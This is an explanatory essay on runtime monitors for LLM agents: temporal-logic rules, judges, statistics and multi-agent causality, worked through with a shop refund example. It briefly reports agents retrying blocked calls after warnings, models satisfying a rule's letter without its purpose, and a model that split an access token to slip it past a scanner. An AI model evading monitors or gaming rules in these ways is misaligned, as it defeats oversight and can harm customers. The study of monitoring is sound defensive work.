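Suppose the shop has three rules. A verify must come before any refund (weight 4), a record must come after every refund (weight 3), and the amount must match the order's price (weight 1). The total weight is 8.

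| Run | Broken rules | Score |
|---|---|---|
| verify, refund, record | none | 1 |
| verify, refund of the wrong amount, record | amount | 1 − 1/8 = 0.875 |
| verify, refund of the wrong amount | record, amount | 1 − 4/8 = 0.5 |
| refund, record | check | 1 − 4/8 = 0.5 |
| lookup | none | 1 |

The third and fourth runs have the same score, although the third contains two bookkeeping errors and in the fourth the agent may have paid a thief. If the shop adds ten minor rules of weight 1 and the agent follows them all in the fourth run, that run's score rises to 1 − 4/18, or 0.78. A broken rule counts only once, so a run with three unchecked refunds scores the same as a run with one.

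Averaging scores across runs makes violations even harder to see. If 980 of 1,000 runs score 1 and the other 20 score 0.5 because the agent paid a refund without checking it first, the average is 0.99.

A single violation of a safety rule may do all the harm the rule is meant to prevent, so partial credit makes little sense. According to *Monitoring Constraints and Metaconstraints with Temporal Logics on Finite Traces* (2020), a trace complies with a DECLARE model only if it satisfies every constraint. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) similarly proposes that certain violations should void an agent's completed task, and calls such a result a "corrupt success".

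Elkoussy and Perez want a partial score because one early arithmetic mistake in a long calculation can break many later rules, and an all-or-nothing score would treat that run like one that ignored the procedure altogether. Training also works better if the model gets some credit for a partial improvement. Since AgentLTL reports a verdict for each rule, the shop can still reject every run with an unchecked refund and use the score to compare the rest.

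### What agents do after a warning

Elkoussy and Perez tested seven models on 12 workflow templates. Each template gives the agent a procedure to carry out using arithmetic tools with uninformative names. In one of them, the agent calls `tool_a` with 1, then 2, and so on. It adds each even result to a total once and each odd result twice, and stops when the total reaches a target. If the target is 10 and the tool returns 2 and then 5, the total goes from 2 to 12, and the answer is 12. The longest procedures take 50 calls. With five difficulty levels and six runs at each, every model completed 360 runs in each of three settings:

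- **No intervention.** The agent finishes, and AgentLTL then scores the trace.
- **Warning.** AgentLTL blocks a call that breaks a rule and warns the agent. If the agent's next call is exactly the same, AgentLTL lets it through.
- **Forced stop.** AgentLTL blocks such calls, and ends the run after three violations of the same rule.

| Model | Compliance: no intervention | Warning | Forced stop | Correct answers: no intervention | Warning | Forced stop |
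|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 0.617 | 0.717 | 0.623 | 32.5% | 30.0% | 27.5% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.789 | 0.961 | 0.877 | 50.8% | 91.1% | 50.0% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 0.874 | 0.829 | 0.799 | 43.3% | 40.3% | 41.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.596 | 0.867 | 0.530 | 55.6% | 78.6% | 32.5% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.909 | 0.896 | 0.937 | 98.9% | 84.2% | 91.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.735 | 0.823 | 0.739 | 94.4% | 71.1% | 64.4% |
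| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.831 | 0.891 | 0.724 | 82.8% | 76.7% | 59.7% |

Warnings raised compliance in five of the seven models. The other two, Qwen3-Next-80B and Qwen3.5-397B, had the highest scores without intervention and got slightly worse with them. Elkoussy and Perez write that the forced stop was the worst setting for four models, but in their figures it gave the lowest compliance for three and the fewest correct answers for five.

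With warnings, the share of correct answers fell for five models. The average rose by two percentage points, but only because Gemma-4-31B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash improved so much.

Schneider's theory covers monitors that halt a program, so it doesn't need to describe what the program does after a refusal. An agent can read the refusal and make a new plan, which may be better or worse than the old one. DeepSeek-V4-Flash made better plans when it received warnings. It made about six more calls per run and passed 76% of the checks on overall order, up from 12%. Elkoussy and Perez observe that warnings kept models working when they would otherwise have stopped too early.

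DeepSeek-V4-Pro lost 23 percentage points in accuracy, probably because the researchers derived the rules for each procedure from a single correct run by a program. In one template, the agent applies `tool_b` to the even numbers in a list and `tool_c` to the odd ones, then adds up the results. If the list is 8, 3, the rules require `tool_b` first, although the sum is the same in either order. Without intervention, DeepSeek-V4-Pro passed only 15% of the checks on overall order but gave the right answer 94% of the time. Many of the warnings were presumably false alarms, and the model may have abandoned plans that were working.

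Deriving the rules from the correct solution may also have inflated the gains, because a warning that the agent has taken the wrong branch gives away part of that solution. A shop's agent would not get this help, since the shop's rules would not contain the answer to the customer's problem.

The forced stop can't break a precedence rule, but it can lower compliance with other rules by ending a run before a required call happens. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's pass rate on the rules about branches fell from 65% to 21% in this setting. Elkoussy and Perez warn that stopping in the middle of a transaction can itself cause harm. In the shop, it could leave a refund paid but not recorded.

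### Ignoring a warning

AgentLTL logged about 135,000 violations in the warning setting, and the agents repeated the blocked call unchanged after only 2.4% of them. That figure understates how often agents broke a rule again after a warning, because it excludes cases where an agent changed one argument and still broke the rule. Gemma-4-26B-A4B alone caused about 96,000 of the violations on arguments and overall order, and it gave slightly fewer correct answers with warnings than without them.

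An override suits the hotel's cleaning charge, where the receptionist may know something that the rule doesn't cover. The refund rule needs guaranteed blocking like Agent-C's, because an override would let an agent pay an unverified customer by asking twice. AgentLTL also has an immediate stop, but Elkoussy and Perez did not test it.

### Order was the weakest point

Elkoussy and Perez divided their rules into six groups, which they call layers:

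| Layer | Weight of each rule | Pass rates of the seven models without intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of branch | 2 | 65–100% |
| Arguments given in the prompt | 1.5 | 74–100% |
| Order of the whole sequence | 4 | 11–69% |
| Order of particular pairs of calls | 3 | 14–81% |
| Number of calls | 3 | 86–98% |
| Exact arguments, including calculated ones | 1 | 68–100% |

Every model was weakest on the layer covering the order of the whole sequence. They usually chose the right tools and arguments but made the calls in the wrong order, or sent several at once when the procedure required one after another.

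This is a reason to check order separately, but it doesn't mean that agents would usually skip an identity check. A whole-sequence rule fails if one call out of fifty is out of place, and some of the required orders were arbitrary. The refund rule, by contrast, concerns only two calls, and their order matters.

### Training a model on the score

The score can also be used as a reward in reinforcement learning, where a model makes many attempts at a task and training makes the better-scoring attempts more likely. Elkoussy and Perez trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small model, on 300 short tasks with 16 attempts at each. They then tested it on two workflow patterns left out of training and on familiar patterns with new tool names.

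| Test | Tasks | Correct answers before | After | Compliance before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two patterns not used in training | 39 | 7.7% | 46.2% | 0.628 | 0.803 |
| Known patterns, new tool names | 39 | 23.1% | 61.5% | 0.647 | 0.772 |
| Full benchmark | 360 | 13.4% | 57.2% | 0.562 | 0.775 |

On the new patterns, accuracy rose by 38.5 percentage points and compliance by 17.5, so the model had evidently learned something more general than a few fixed sequences. On the full benchmark, it also needed an average of 9 calls instead of 51.

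It is unclear how much of this gain came from the temporal rules. The compliance score made up only half of the reward. A quarter depended on whether the answer was correct, and a quarter on how closely the trace matched the correct one. Elkoussy and Perez did not train a model without the compliance score, so the other two parts might have produced much of the gain. They also trained only one model.

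On one pattern, a small nested loop, the model's correct answers fell from six of seven tasks before training to one of seven afterwards. Elkoussy and Perez explain that the untrained model had produced very short traces that met permissive rules without carrying out the loop. This explanation is hard to reconcile with six correct answers, since the answer depends on what the tools return.

### Keeping only the letter of a rule

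A model trained on such a score might learn to satisfy the rules without serving their purpose. In the shop example, an agent that looks up the order and does nothing else scores 1. If the rule counted every call to `verify` as a check, an agent could also satisfy it by calling `verify` before every refund and ignoring the result.

Elkoussy and Perez argue that their model did not simply learn to comply by doing nothing, because its accuracy and the similarity of its traces to the correct ones rose along with its compliance. This is some evidence for their claim, but the reward included all three measures, so training pushed all three up. A stronger test would reward the model only for following the rules and then measure something the rules leave out, such as whether it pays customers whose check has failed.

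Their study of source-code questions, which involved no training, shows how easily a run can satisfy a rule without achieving the rule's purpose. They asked three models where functions and classes were defined in 16 open-source projects. The rule was that every name in the answer must have appeared in a file the agent had read. A second prompt told the models to answer only from what they had read, and to say they didn't know if they couldn't find the answer.

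With that stricter prompt, the share of Gemma-4-31B's runs that satisfied the rule rose from 1.6% to 13.1%, but 71% of the runs that satisfied it were refusals. A refusal satisfies the rule because it names no location to check. The model was following its instructions, and a refusal may be better than a guess, but the verdict alone doesn't show that the user got no answer. The smallest model, Qwen3.5-9B, often satisfied the rule by reading a file and then wrongly naming it as the function's location.

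Under the ordinary prompt, the two larger models gave correct answers that broke the rule in about half of their runs. Elkoussy and Perez suspect that these answers came from memory, and say in support that the models did worse on less popular projects. But in their detailed results, 52% of answers were correct for the least popular projects and 24% for the most popular. An answer also breaks the rule if just one of its names is missing from the files, so an agent that did its research can still break it. The study therefore doesn't establish how often the models skipped the research and relied on memory, as in the opening example.

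### Rerunning the rules after a change

Developers can also use temporal rules as regression tests, which they rerun after each change to check that earlier behavior still works. Regression tests for ordinary programs often compare the output with stored text. A language model words its answers differently each time, so this comparison fails even when nothing is wrong. Temporal rules instead check the order of the model's tool calls, which varies less.

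*An Approach to Checking Correctness for Agentic Systems* (2025) presents Oroboro, a Python package based on the temporal rules that engineers use to test chip designs. The experiment uses a tutorial example from Google's Agent Development Kit, in which a weather agent passes greetings and farewells to two other agents. There are three rules:

- After a transfer to the greeting agent, the next call must be `say_hello`, and the one after that must return control to the weather agent.
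- After a transfer to the farewell agent, the same must happen with `say_goodbye`.
- After control returns to the weather agent, the next call must fetch the weather or transfer to one of the other two agents.

In the test conversation, the user asks for a greeting and the weather, then names New York. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet in all three agents, ten runs produced no violations. When the greeting and farewell agents instead used a version of Llama 3.2 small enough to run on a laptop, three of ten runs failed. In the printed example, the greeting agent said hello, transferred control to itself, and told the user that it had no access to current weather, although the weather agent did. Oroboro reported the failure at the third call, where control should have returned to the weather agent.

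The test caught a fault that a check of the final answer would have missed, because the conversation still ended with the correct weather for New York. The conversation never included a goodbye, so it did not test the second rule. A rule that no run triggers always passes, so a developer should count how often each rule applied as well as how often it failed. The experiment changed only the model, although the method is also meant for changes to prompts and code.

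Ten runs per version are too few for a regression test of an agent. If the two versions were equally reliable and three of the 20 runs failed, all three failures would come from the same version about one time in five. Ten runs without a failure are also compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true failure rate as high as 26%. To rule out a rate above 1%, a developer would need about 300 runs without a failure, repeated after each change of model or prompt.

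## TRAC: language models label the events, temporal logic judges their order

Some rules concern events that don't appear as tool calls. Suppose a refund ends the customer's extended guarantee, and the shop requires the agent to warn the customer before issuing the refund. The warning is a sentence in the chat, so a monitor that reads only tool calls can't tell whether the agent gave it.

*Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith, 2026) presents TRAC (Temporal Rule Assessment and Compliance), which uses a language model to identify the events in each step of a run and a temporal formula to check whether their order is permitted. TRAC needs only the agent's inputs and outputs, so a company can use it with a model that it rents and can't inspect.

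### Turning messages into events

After each step, TRAC gives the labeller the conversation so far, and the labeller returns the names of the events that occurred at that step. The labeller may need the earlier messages, because "Yes, it will" is a warning only if the customer has just asked whether the guarantee will end. Any program can serve as the labeller, so the shop could keep using its tool log for `refund` and `verify` and use a language model only for `warn`.

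The shop still has to define the event in the prompt, because people would disagree about whether an agent that sends a link to the terms and conditions has given a warning. In TRAC's experiments, the labelling prompt contained the text of the step, the events to look for and, in some cases, a few examples.

*SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, describes a similar system called TemporalGuard, which labels the messages of a conversation and checks them against past-time formulas.

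### Rewriting the rule after each event

To reach a verdict, TRAC uses progression. Like NASA's Eagle, it rewrites the formula after each event, leaving only what the rest of the run still has to satisfy. If prg(A) stands for what remains of A after the current event, these are the main rules:

| Formula | What remains after the event |
|---|---|
| an event name | true if the event has just occurred, otherwise false |
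| ¬A | ¬prg(A) |
| A ∧ B | prg(A) ∧ prg(B) |
| next A | A |
| eventually A | prg(A) ∨ eventually A |
| always A | prg(A) ∧ always A |
| A until B | prg(B) ∨ (prg(A) ∧ (A until B)) |

The weak until progresses in the same way as the ordinary one. TRAC's logic has no past operators, so the refund rule takes its forward-looking form, here called F:

`F = ¬refund W verify`

`prg(F) = prg(verify) ∨ (prg(¬refund) ∧ F)`

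Here is the calculation for traces 1 and 2:

| Trace | Event | Calculation | What remains | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | verify(u1) | true ∨ (true ∧ F) | true | kept for good |
| 1 | lookup(u1) | | true | kept for good |
| 1 | refund(u1) | | true | kept for good |
| 2 | lookup(u1) | false ∨ (true ∧ F) | F | undecided |
| 2 | refund(u1) | false ∨ (false ∧ F) | false | broken for good |
| 2 | verify(u1) | | false | broken for good |

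In trace 2, the lookup leaves the rule unchanged. The refund then makes both halves false, so the rule is false and the late verify can't change that.

Most LTL monitors instead turn the formula into a state machine before the run. Alamdari and colleagues prefer progression because a developer can add a rule during a run without rebuilding anything, and because the remaining formula is still readable. After an unrecorded refund, for example, the remaining formula contains `eventually record`, which the developer can translate into a reminder for the agent.

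Progression can be slow to detect that a formula can no longer be satisfied. Suppose one rule requires a record at some point and another forbids records. No run can satisfy both, but progression leaves `eventually record ∧ always ¬record` unchanged until a record occurs, so the verdict stays undecided. Winkler, Klassen and colleagues (2026), in *Progression- vs Automata-based Anticipatory Monitoring of LTL over Finite Traces (Extended Version)*, solve this by checking after each event whether any continuation could still satisfy the remaining formula. Their method handled 18% more test cases than state machines, which took too long to build for large formulas. Where both methods worked, the state machines were about twice as fast.

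Once a rule is broken for good, plain TRAC can't report a second violation in the same run. The experiments therefore used a version that restarts the rule after a verdict. The printed algorithm restarts it after "kept for good" as well as "broken for good", which causes a false alarm with the refund rule. On trace 1, the verify satisfies the rule, the rule restarts, and the refund then counts as a violation. A shop could avoid this by defining the label as "this customer has passed a check", which stays true after the check, or by restarting only after violations.

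### Language models as judges of order

The simpler alternative is to give a language model the whole log and the rules in English and ask which steps broke which rule. Alamdari and colleagues compared the two approaches on logs from simulated tasks:

| Setting | Agent's task | Number of rules | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPC-Trucks | deliver 20 packages with one truck | 27 | deliver package 2 before package 1 |
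| TextWorld | cook a meal | 4 | after taking an item, examine it in the next step |
| ScienceWorld | use a thermometer | 5 | measure substance B's temperature before putting it in a box |

They scored each method by F1, which combines the share of reported verdicts that were right with the share of true verdicts that the method found. TRAC with a language model as labeller did best in all three settings, and small labellers matched or beat the largest judges, including Gemini 2.5 Pro. Giving the judges examples and the correct labels for every step did not reliably help them, which suggests that they struggled mainly with the order of the events rather than with recognising them.

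The comparison favours TRAC in one respect, because the answer key came from TRAC with perfect labels. TRAC could therefore lose points only through labelling mistakes, while a judge could also lose points by reading the English rule differently from the person who wrote the formula. For example, one cooking rule allows the agent to take the knife only if it cuts something within four steps, and counts the violation at the fourth step. A judge that flagged the step where the agent took the knife would have identified the mistake but given the wrong step for it.

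The labellers' own accuracy varied more by setting than by model:

| Labeller | Released | IPC-Trucks | TextWorld | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 2024 | 77% | 87% | 98% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 2024 | 79% | 98% | 99% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2024 | 78% | 98% | 98% |
| GPT-4.1 | 2025 | 78% | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2025 | 79% | 98% | 98% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2025 | 78% | 99% | 99% |

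Alamdari and colleagues call the models highly effective labellers, but the truck results seem to contradict this. A larger model didn't help there, so the task itself was probably the cause. Whether a storage area in the truck is free depends on every earlier loading and unloading, but the labelling prompt asks about a single action.

To find out what makes judging hard, the team also generated artificial logs in which each step mentions a random animal, shape, colour and number. Labelling is trivial in such logs, and a model can't use knowledge of the world to guess what comes next. The simple rule required event A to occur and event B to occur some time later. The complex rule permitted 16 sequences of events, all with the same ending. Half the logs satisfied the rule, so guessing would be right half the time.

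- **Distance.** The gap between A and B ranged from 1 to 1,000 steps. With the simple rule, the smaller models began to fail at a gap of about 10 and fell to nearly the level of guessing, while the frontier models stayed accurate. With the complex rule, the frontier models declined too.
- **Number of rules.** As the number of rules rose from 1 to 20, the smaller models got worse on simple rules, and all the models got worse on complex ones.
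- **Details per step.** Adding irrelevant objects to each step had the same effect.

Longer gaps also required longer logs, so some of the decline with distance may come from length alone. Stating the rule more precisely or adding the LTL formula did not reliably help. The models had no tools, so they could not, for example, write a short program to search the log. They were released between mid-2024 and mid-2025, and the leading companies have released much stronger models since, so the point at which accuracy starts to fall has probably moved.

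Length also lowers accuracy on more realistic logs. *Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026) tested how well models choose the better of two agent runs. Accuracy was fairly stable for runs under 4,000 tokens but dropped sharply above 32,000, where several models did worse than chance. Some models also overlooked a final safety violation when it followed a series of helpful steps.

A language model can judge short logs very well. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) inserted single faults into a scripted support agent's correct runs, which normally took six steps. In 50 of the faulty runs, the agent paid a refund without checking that the order was eligible. Qwen 2.5 14B, instructed to check each step, flagged all 50 and none of the 100 correct runs. When the same model was given only the customer's request and the final reply, it could not distinguish these refunds from correct ones, because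 the replies were identical. A smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, flagged every correct run. Mohammadi's ordinary program with eight fixed rules also caught all 50 unchecked refunds without a false alarm, so this particular check doesn't need a language model.

A judge's verdict also has to reach someone who can act on it. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied their company's ordering agent for a coffee brand, which must get a clear confirmation before it places an order. In 100 conversations, the automatic quality gate flagged nothing, while human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. In a larger set of 220 conversations, the judge wrote 114 notes about faulty confirmations or shopping carts, but its scoring form had no category for them, so it filed 113 under "brand voice". The gate also didn't read the judge's scores. If each rule has its own formula, a missing confirmation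 at least appears under its own name.

A judge may still be the better choice when nobody has written a rule for the behaviour. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that split an access token into two fragments to get it past a scanner. Each step in such a sequence can look acceptable even though the sequence as a whole is not. OpenAI responded with a monitor that reviews the whole run so far and can pause it until the user has looked at it.

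### One wrong label can excuse a violation

Alamdari and colleagues prove that TRAC's final verdicts are correct if every label is correct. Under a precedence rule, one check is enough for the rest of the run, so mislabelling a single event as a check can cause TRAC to miss every later violation.

Suppose the agent checks identities in the chat, so the labeller has to recognise `verify` from text. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose each unrelated message has a 1% chance of being mislabelled `verify`, independently of the others. If the agent pays a refund without checking the customer's identity after 100 such messages, the chance that none was mislabelled is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. In the other 63% of cases, a false `verify` has already satisfied the rule, so the monitor misses the violation.

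| Chance of a false `verify` per message | Violations excused after 10 messages | After 100 messages |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 18% | 87% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% |

The opposite error, a false alarm caused by missing a real check, is much rarer. If a customer passes one check, the labeller has one chance to miss it and 100 chances to report a check that never happened. Real errors are probably not independent, since a labeller that mislabels a phrase once may mislabel it each time. That would concentrate the errors in fewer runs and lower the 63% somewhat.

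Overall accuracy, even at the 98% or 99% reached in two of TRAC's settings, is a poor measure of this risk because most events are absent from most steps, so a labeller can score well by usually answering "no". The shop should measure how often the labeller reports a check when there was none, and test this on messages that resemble checks, such as "I'll verify that for you in a moment".

The shop can avoid the problem for `verify` by taking it from the identity service. For `warn`, where the text is the only evidence, the shop could make the labeller quote the sentence that contains the warning and have ordinary code confirm that the agent wrote it. It could also require a new warning for each refund, so that only messages sent since the last refund count towards the next one.

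### Predicting a violation a few steps ahead

An extended version of TRAC tries to prevent violations. At each step, it has a model generate several possible continuations of the run, labels them and progresses the rule through each one. The share that breaks the rule is the estimated risk. If the agent pays without a warning in 3 of 10 continuations, for example, the estimate is 30%. In the experiments, the monitor looked three steps ahead and intervened when the risk exceeded a threshold. Alamdari and colleagues tested three interventions:

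- **Resampling.** The model produces five possible outputs, and TRAC uses the one with the fewest predicted violations.
- **Reminder.** TRAC adds what remains of the rule to the prompt, in plain English, and tells the model to double-check.
- **Substitution.** A second copy of the model, which has instructions to follow the rules but not to complete the task, chooses the next action.

The agents delivered packages, cooked meals or mixed paints, with 40 runs for each method. Violation rates fell overall, and at least one of the three interventions helped in every combination of model and setting. Task performance did not fall significantly. This is encouraging, but the standard is generous, because a company can't know beforehand which intervention will work for its own agent. The researchers also picked models that were capable enough to attempt the tasks but still broke rules fairly often,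 so a model that rarely breaks them has less to gain.

The estimate is rough. The sampled continuations contain no new input, so in a shop the monitor would have to predict the agent's next three steps without the customer's replies. The experiments also sampled continuations at a temperature of 0.8, while the agent acted at 0.2, which makes the sampled behaviour more varied than the agent's own. A small sample can also miss a real danger. If the true risk is 10%, five continuations will all look harmless 59% of the time.

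For the refund rule, a gate that blocks unchecked refunds is simpler and more reliable than prediction. Prediction is more useful for rules a gate can't enforce, such as one requiring the agent to record each refund within three steps. *Watchdogs and Oracles* (2025) proposes a similar division, in which language models may help predict violations, but formal methods still handle enforcement and the system ignores predictions it can't verify.

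### What clean runs can establish

A clean run shows only that no violation occurred in that run, and even a long series of clean runs doesn't rule out violations in other runs. The figure of about 300 clean runs for a regression test comes from a short calculation.

Suppose the agent breaks the rule in a share p of its runs. If the runs are independent, the chance that n of them are all clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. After n clean runs, the tester can reject any value of p that would have made this result less than 5% likely. The largest value that survives satisfies:

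`(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05`, so `p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)`

For small p, the natural logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p, and the logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The equation then becomes −np ≈ −3, or p ≈ 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

| Clean runs | Highest violation rate at 95% confidence | 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 15% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 6% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

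Mohammadi gives an upper limit of 3.6%, instead of 3.0%, on the false-alarm rate of the judge that flagged none of 100 correct runs, because he used a two-sided interval, which is a little wider. If 5% of live runs contained a fault, only 55% of the judge's alarms would be right at a false-alarm rate of 3.6%, compared with all of them at a rate of zero.

A rate of 1% may also be too high for a shop. If the shop has 10,000 refund conversations a day, 300 clean test runs are compatible with up to 100 unchecked refunds a day. Lowering this bound to one a day would take about 30,000 clean runs.

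The bound applies only to violations that the monitor can detect. In the labelling example, the monitor caught 37% of violations, so 300 runs without an alarm would show only that detectable violations occur in less than about 1% of runs, and the rate of all violations could be as high as 2.7%. Runs in which the agent never reaches a refund don't count toward the 300.

Repeating the test until it passes also undermines the bound. If the tester starts again after every violation, an agent that fails 2% of the time will eventually produce 300 clean runs in a row by luck. Counting all the runs is fairer. One violation in 300 runs gives an upper limit of about 1.6%.

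*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that repeated trials are comparable only if earlier ones leave the outside world unchanged. If a test run marks u1 as verified in the shop's database and nobody resets it, the next run starts with u1 already verified, so the two runs are not independent.

Repeating the same few tasks is not enough either. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) treats an evaluation as two draws, first of a task and then of a run on that task. Suppose an agent always skips the check on 5% of tasks, say those where the customer writes in a hurry, and never skips it on the rest. If a tester runs 30 randomly chosen tasks ten times each, there is a 21% chance that none of them is among that 5%, and then all 300 runs will include the check. With 300 different tasks run once each, the chance of missing the problem is practically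 zero.

Those 300 runs are evidence about one model, with one prompt and one set of tools, serving customers like those in the test. Changing the prompt or the model produces a different agent with its own violation rate, so a regression test has to start the count again. Detecting a change in average performance takes fewer runs than bounding a rare failure, but one run of each version is seldom enough. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) estimates that it takes about nine runs of each version to detect a two-point improvement in a benchmark score, and 36 to detect a one-point improvement.

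A change of users can matter just as much. *Physical AI* (2026) gives the same bound for robot trials and warns that the bound does not show how a system will cope with new conditions. Dishonest customers are especially difficult because they don't choose their words at random. If one phrasing in 10,000 persuades the agent to skip the check, 300 ordinary test conversations will almost certainly miss it, but a thief who discovers it can use it every time. The shop can detect such a change by continuing to run the monitor on live conversations and counting the violations.

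## Several agents at once: what "before" means without a single log

All the rules so far apply to traces in which the events have a single order. A shop that divides the refund work between several agents may not have such a trace, because each agent runs separately and writes its own log. Suppose one agent, the checker, verifies customers, and another, the payer, issues refunds. They communicate only by sending each other messages. An engineer merges their logs by time:

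| Time | Agent | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00:00 | checker | verify(u1), identity matches |
| 10:00:01 | checker | sends the result to the payer |
| 10:00:02 | payer | refund(u1) for a kettle |
| 10:00:03 | payer | receives the result |
| 10:00:04 | payer | refund(u1) for a toaster |

A monitor for `always (refund → once verify)` passes this log, since both refunds come after the verify. But the payer refunded the kettle before it received any message about the check, so that refund can't have depended on the check's result.

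As with Curiosity's logs, wrong timestamps can make a correct run look wrong. In an example from lecture notes at UC Irvine, one airline server sells the last seat on a flight and then tells a second server that the flight is full. The second server's clock is slow, so the merged log shows a ticket sold five minutes after the flight filled.

### Happened before

Lamport (1978), in *Time, Clocks, and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System*, defined "before" without using clocks. Event a happened before event b in these cases:

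- The same agent performed both, and a came first.
- a is the sending of a message, and b is the receipt of that message.
- A chain of such steps leads from a to b.

Two events are concurrent if neither happened before the other. In the merged log, the verify happened before the toaster refund because the message connects them. No chain connects the verify with the kettle refund in either direction, so they are concurrent even though their timestamps are two seconds apart.

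For several agents, the refund rule should therefore require a verify that happened before each refund in Lamport's sense. This is still a fairly weak requirement because, as Lamport explains it, the relation means only that the first event could have affected the second. If the checker had verified the customer and then sent the payer an unrelated message, the chain from the verify to the refund would still exist.

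### Vector clocks

Lamport tracked the relation during a run by giving each process a counter and attaching its value to every message. The receiver moves its own counter past that value. An event that happened before another always gets the lower number, but concurrent events can also get different numbers, so a lower number doesn't prove that one event happened before the other. In the example, the kettle refund gets 1 and sending the result gets 2, although the two are concurrent.

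A vector clock solves this by keeping one counter for each agent:

1. At each of its own events, an agent adds 1 to its own entry.
2. It attaches the whole clock to every message it sends.
3. When it receives a message, it first takes the larger value for each entry and then adds 1 to its own.

Here are the clocks for the five events, with the checker's entry first:

| Event | Calculation | Clock |
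|---|---|---|
| verify | first event of the checker | (1, 0) |
| send | second event of the checker | (2, 0) |
| kettle refund | first event of the payer | (0, 1) |
| receive | larger entries of (0, 1) and (2, 0), then add 1 | (2, 2) |
| toaster refund | third event of the payer | (2, 3) |

One event happened before another exactly when none of its entries is larger and at least one is smaller. Comparing all ten pairs gives:

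| | send | kettle refund | receive | toaster refund |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| verify | before | concurrent | before | before |
| send | | concurrent | before | before |
| kettle refund | | | before | before |
| receive | | | | before |

For example, the verify has clock (1, 0) and the kettle refund has clock (0, 1). Each clock is larger in one entry, so the two events are concurrent. A monitor can determine from the refund's clock alone that no checker event happened before the refund, because the checker's entry is 0.

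Course notes from Temple University's *CIS 307* point out that the clocks get large with many participants, that the participants have to be known in advance, and that the clocks don't measure elapsed time. A rule that a check expires after 24 hours would therefore also need ordinary timestamps.

With such clocks, a central monitor can consider every order of events that fits the messages, not just the order in the log. *Online Efficient Predictive Safety Analysis of Multithreaded Programs* (Sen, Roşu and Agha) uses this to predict violations from successful runs. Massart and Meuter note in *Efficient online monitoring of Ltl properties for asynchronous distributed systems* that checking these orders against LTL rules is NP-complete in general, so no known method is fast in every case.

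The plain refund rule is much easier to check, because the monitor only has to look for a verify among the events that happened before each refund. If it finds one, that verify comes first in every possible order. Otherwise, some possible order puts the refund ahead of every verify and breaks the rule.

### One workflow for several agents

The payer could also make this check itself before it pays. In *Causal Past Logic for Runtime Verification of Distributed LLM Agent Workflows*, Bollig (2026) presents a logic for such decisions and adds it to ZipperGen, an open-source Python framework for coordinating AI agents.

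*Provable Coordination for LLM Agents via Message Sequence Charts* (Bollig, Függer and Nowak, 2026) describes the ZipperGen framework. A programmer writes one workflow for all the agents, and ZipperGen derives a separate program for each. Each branch has an owner, the agent that chooses which path to take, and ZipperGen adds messages that tell the other agents the choice. The agents can never get stuck waiting for each other, whatever the language models produce.

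In their first example, an action can easily happen before its check is finished. A planning agent sends a plan to a human reviewer and then to the agent that carries it out. The reviewer and that agent work at the same time, so the review affects the final report but doesn't delay the execution. If the reviewer happened to finish first, a merged log would look as though the plan had been approved in time. To guarantee the order, the programmer has to write a workflow in which a message leads from the approval to the action. ZipperGen then preserves that order in the agents' programs.

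For a simple refund, it may be enough for the payer to wait for the checker's message and pay only if the identity matched. The logic becomes useful when results can change, reach the payer through other agents, or arrive out of order.

### The refund rule in Causal Past Logic

A formula in Causal Past Logic (CPL) is true or false at one event of one agent. It can refer to another agent's events only if they happened before that event, and Bollig calls these events visible. These are the main expressions, with "previously" and "since" working as in the rover monitors but only along one agent's own events:

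| Expression | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `@B(φ)` | φ is true at the latest visible event of agent B |
| `@B.x` | the value of variable x at that event |
| `P_B(φ)` | φ is true at some visible event of agent B |

Suppose the checker stores the outcome of each check in a variable called `status`. The payer should issue a refund only if this condition is true:

`P_Checker(status = matched)`

No checker event is visible at the kettle refund, so the condition is false and the payer doesn't pay. The condition is true at the toaster refund.

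If the agents serve several customers in one run, this version has the same fault as the plain refund rule, since a check on u1 permits a refund to u2. Adding `customer = u2` inside the brackets wouldn't help in general, because variables there belong to the checker and the payer's customer changes. The checker can instead keep a set, `passed`, of the customers whose identity matched:

`customer ∈ @Checker.passed`

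Here, `customer` is the payer's own variable. The whole set is then sent with the messages, so a shop with many customers would probably do better with a separate run for each.

In CPL, missing information leads to refusal as long as the rule writer is careful with "not". If the payer has heard nothing from the checker, `@Checker(status ≠ failed)` is false, so the payer refuses to pay. But `¬@Checker(status = failed)` is true, so a payer using this second version would pay without any check.

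### How the information travels

Each agent's monitor keeps a vector clock and a table with one row per agent. Each row records the truth values of the formulas and their parts at that agent's latest visible event, along with any variables that other agents' formulas refer to. ZipperGen attaches the clock and the table to every message.

When a message arrives, the receiver compares the message's clock with its own, entry by entry. For each agent, the receiver copies the message's row if the message has the higher count, and otherwise keeps its own row.

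Suppose the checker finds a match and reports it to a third agent at the help desk. It then learns that the customer's document was stolen, changes `status` to `withdrawn`, and informs the payer directly. The help desk's message about the match reaches the payer last:

| Message to the payer | Checker's count in the message | Checker's count at the payer | Status the payer keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
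| from the checker | 4 | 0 | withdrawn |
| from the help desk | 2 | 4 | withdrawn |

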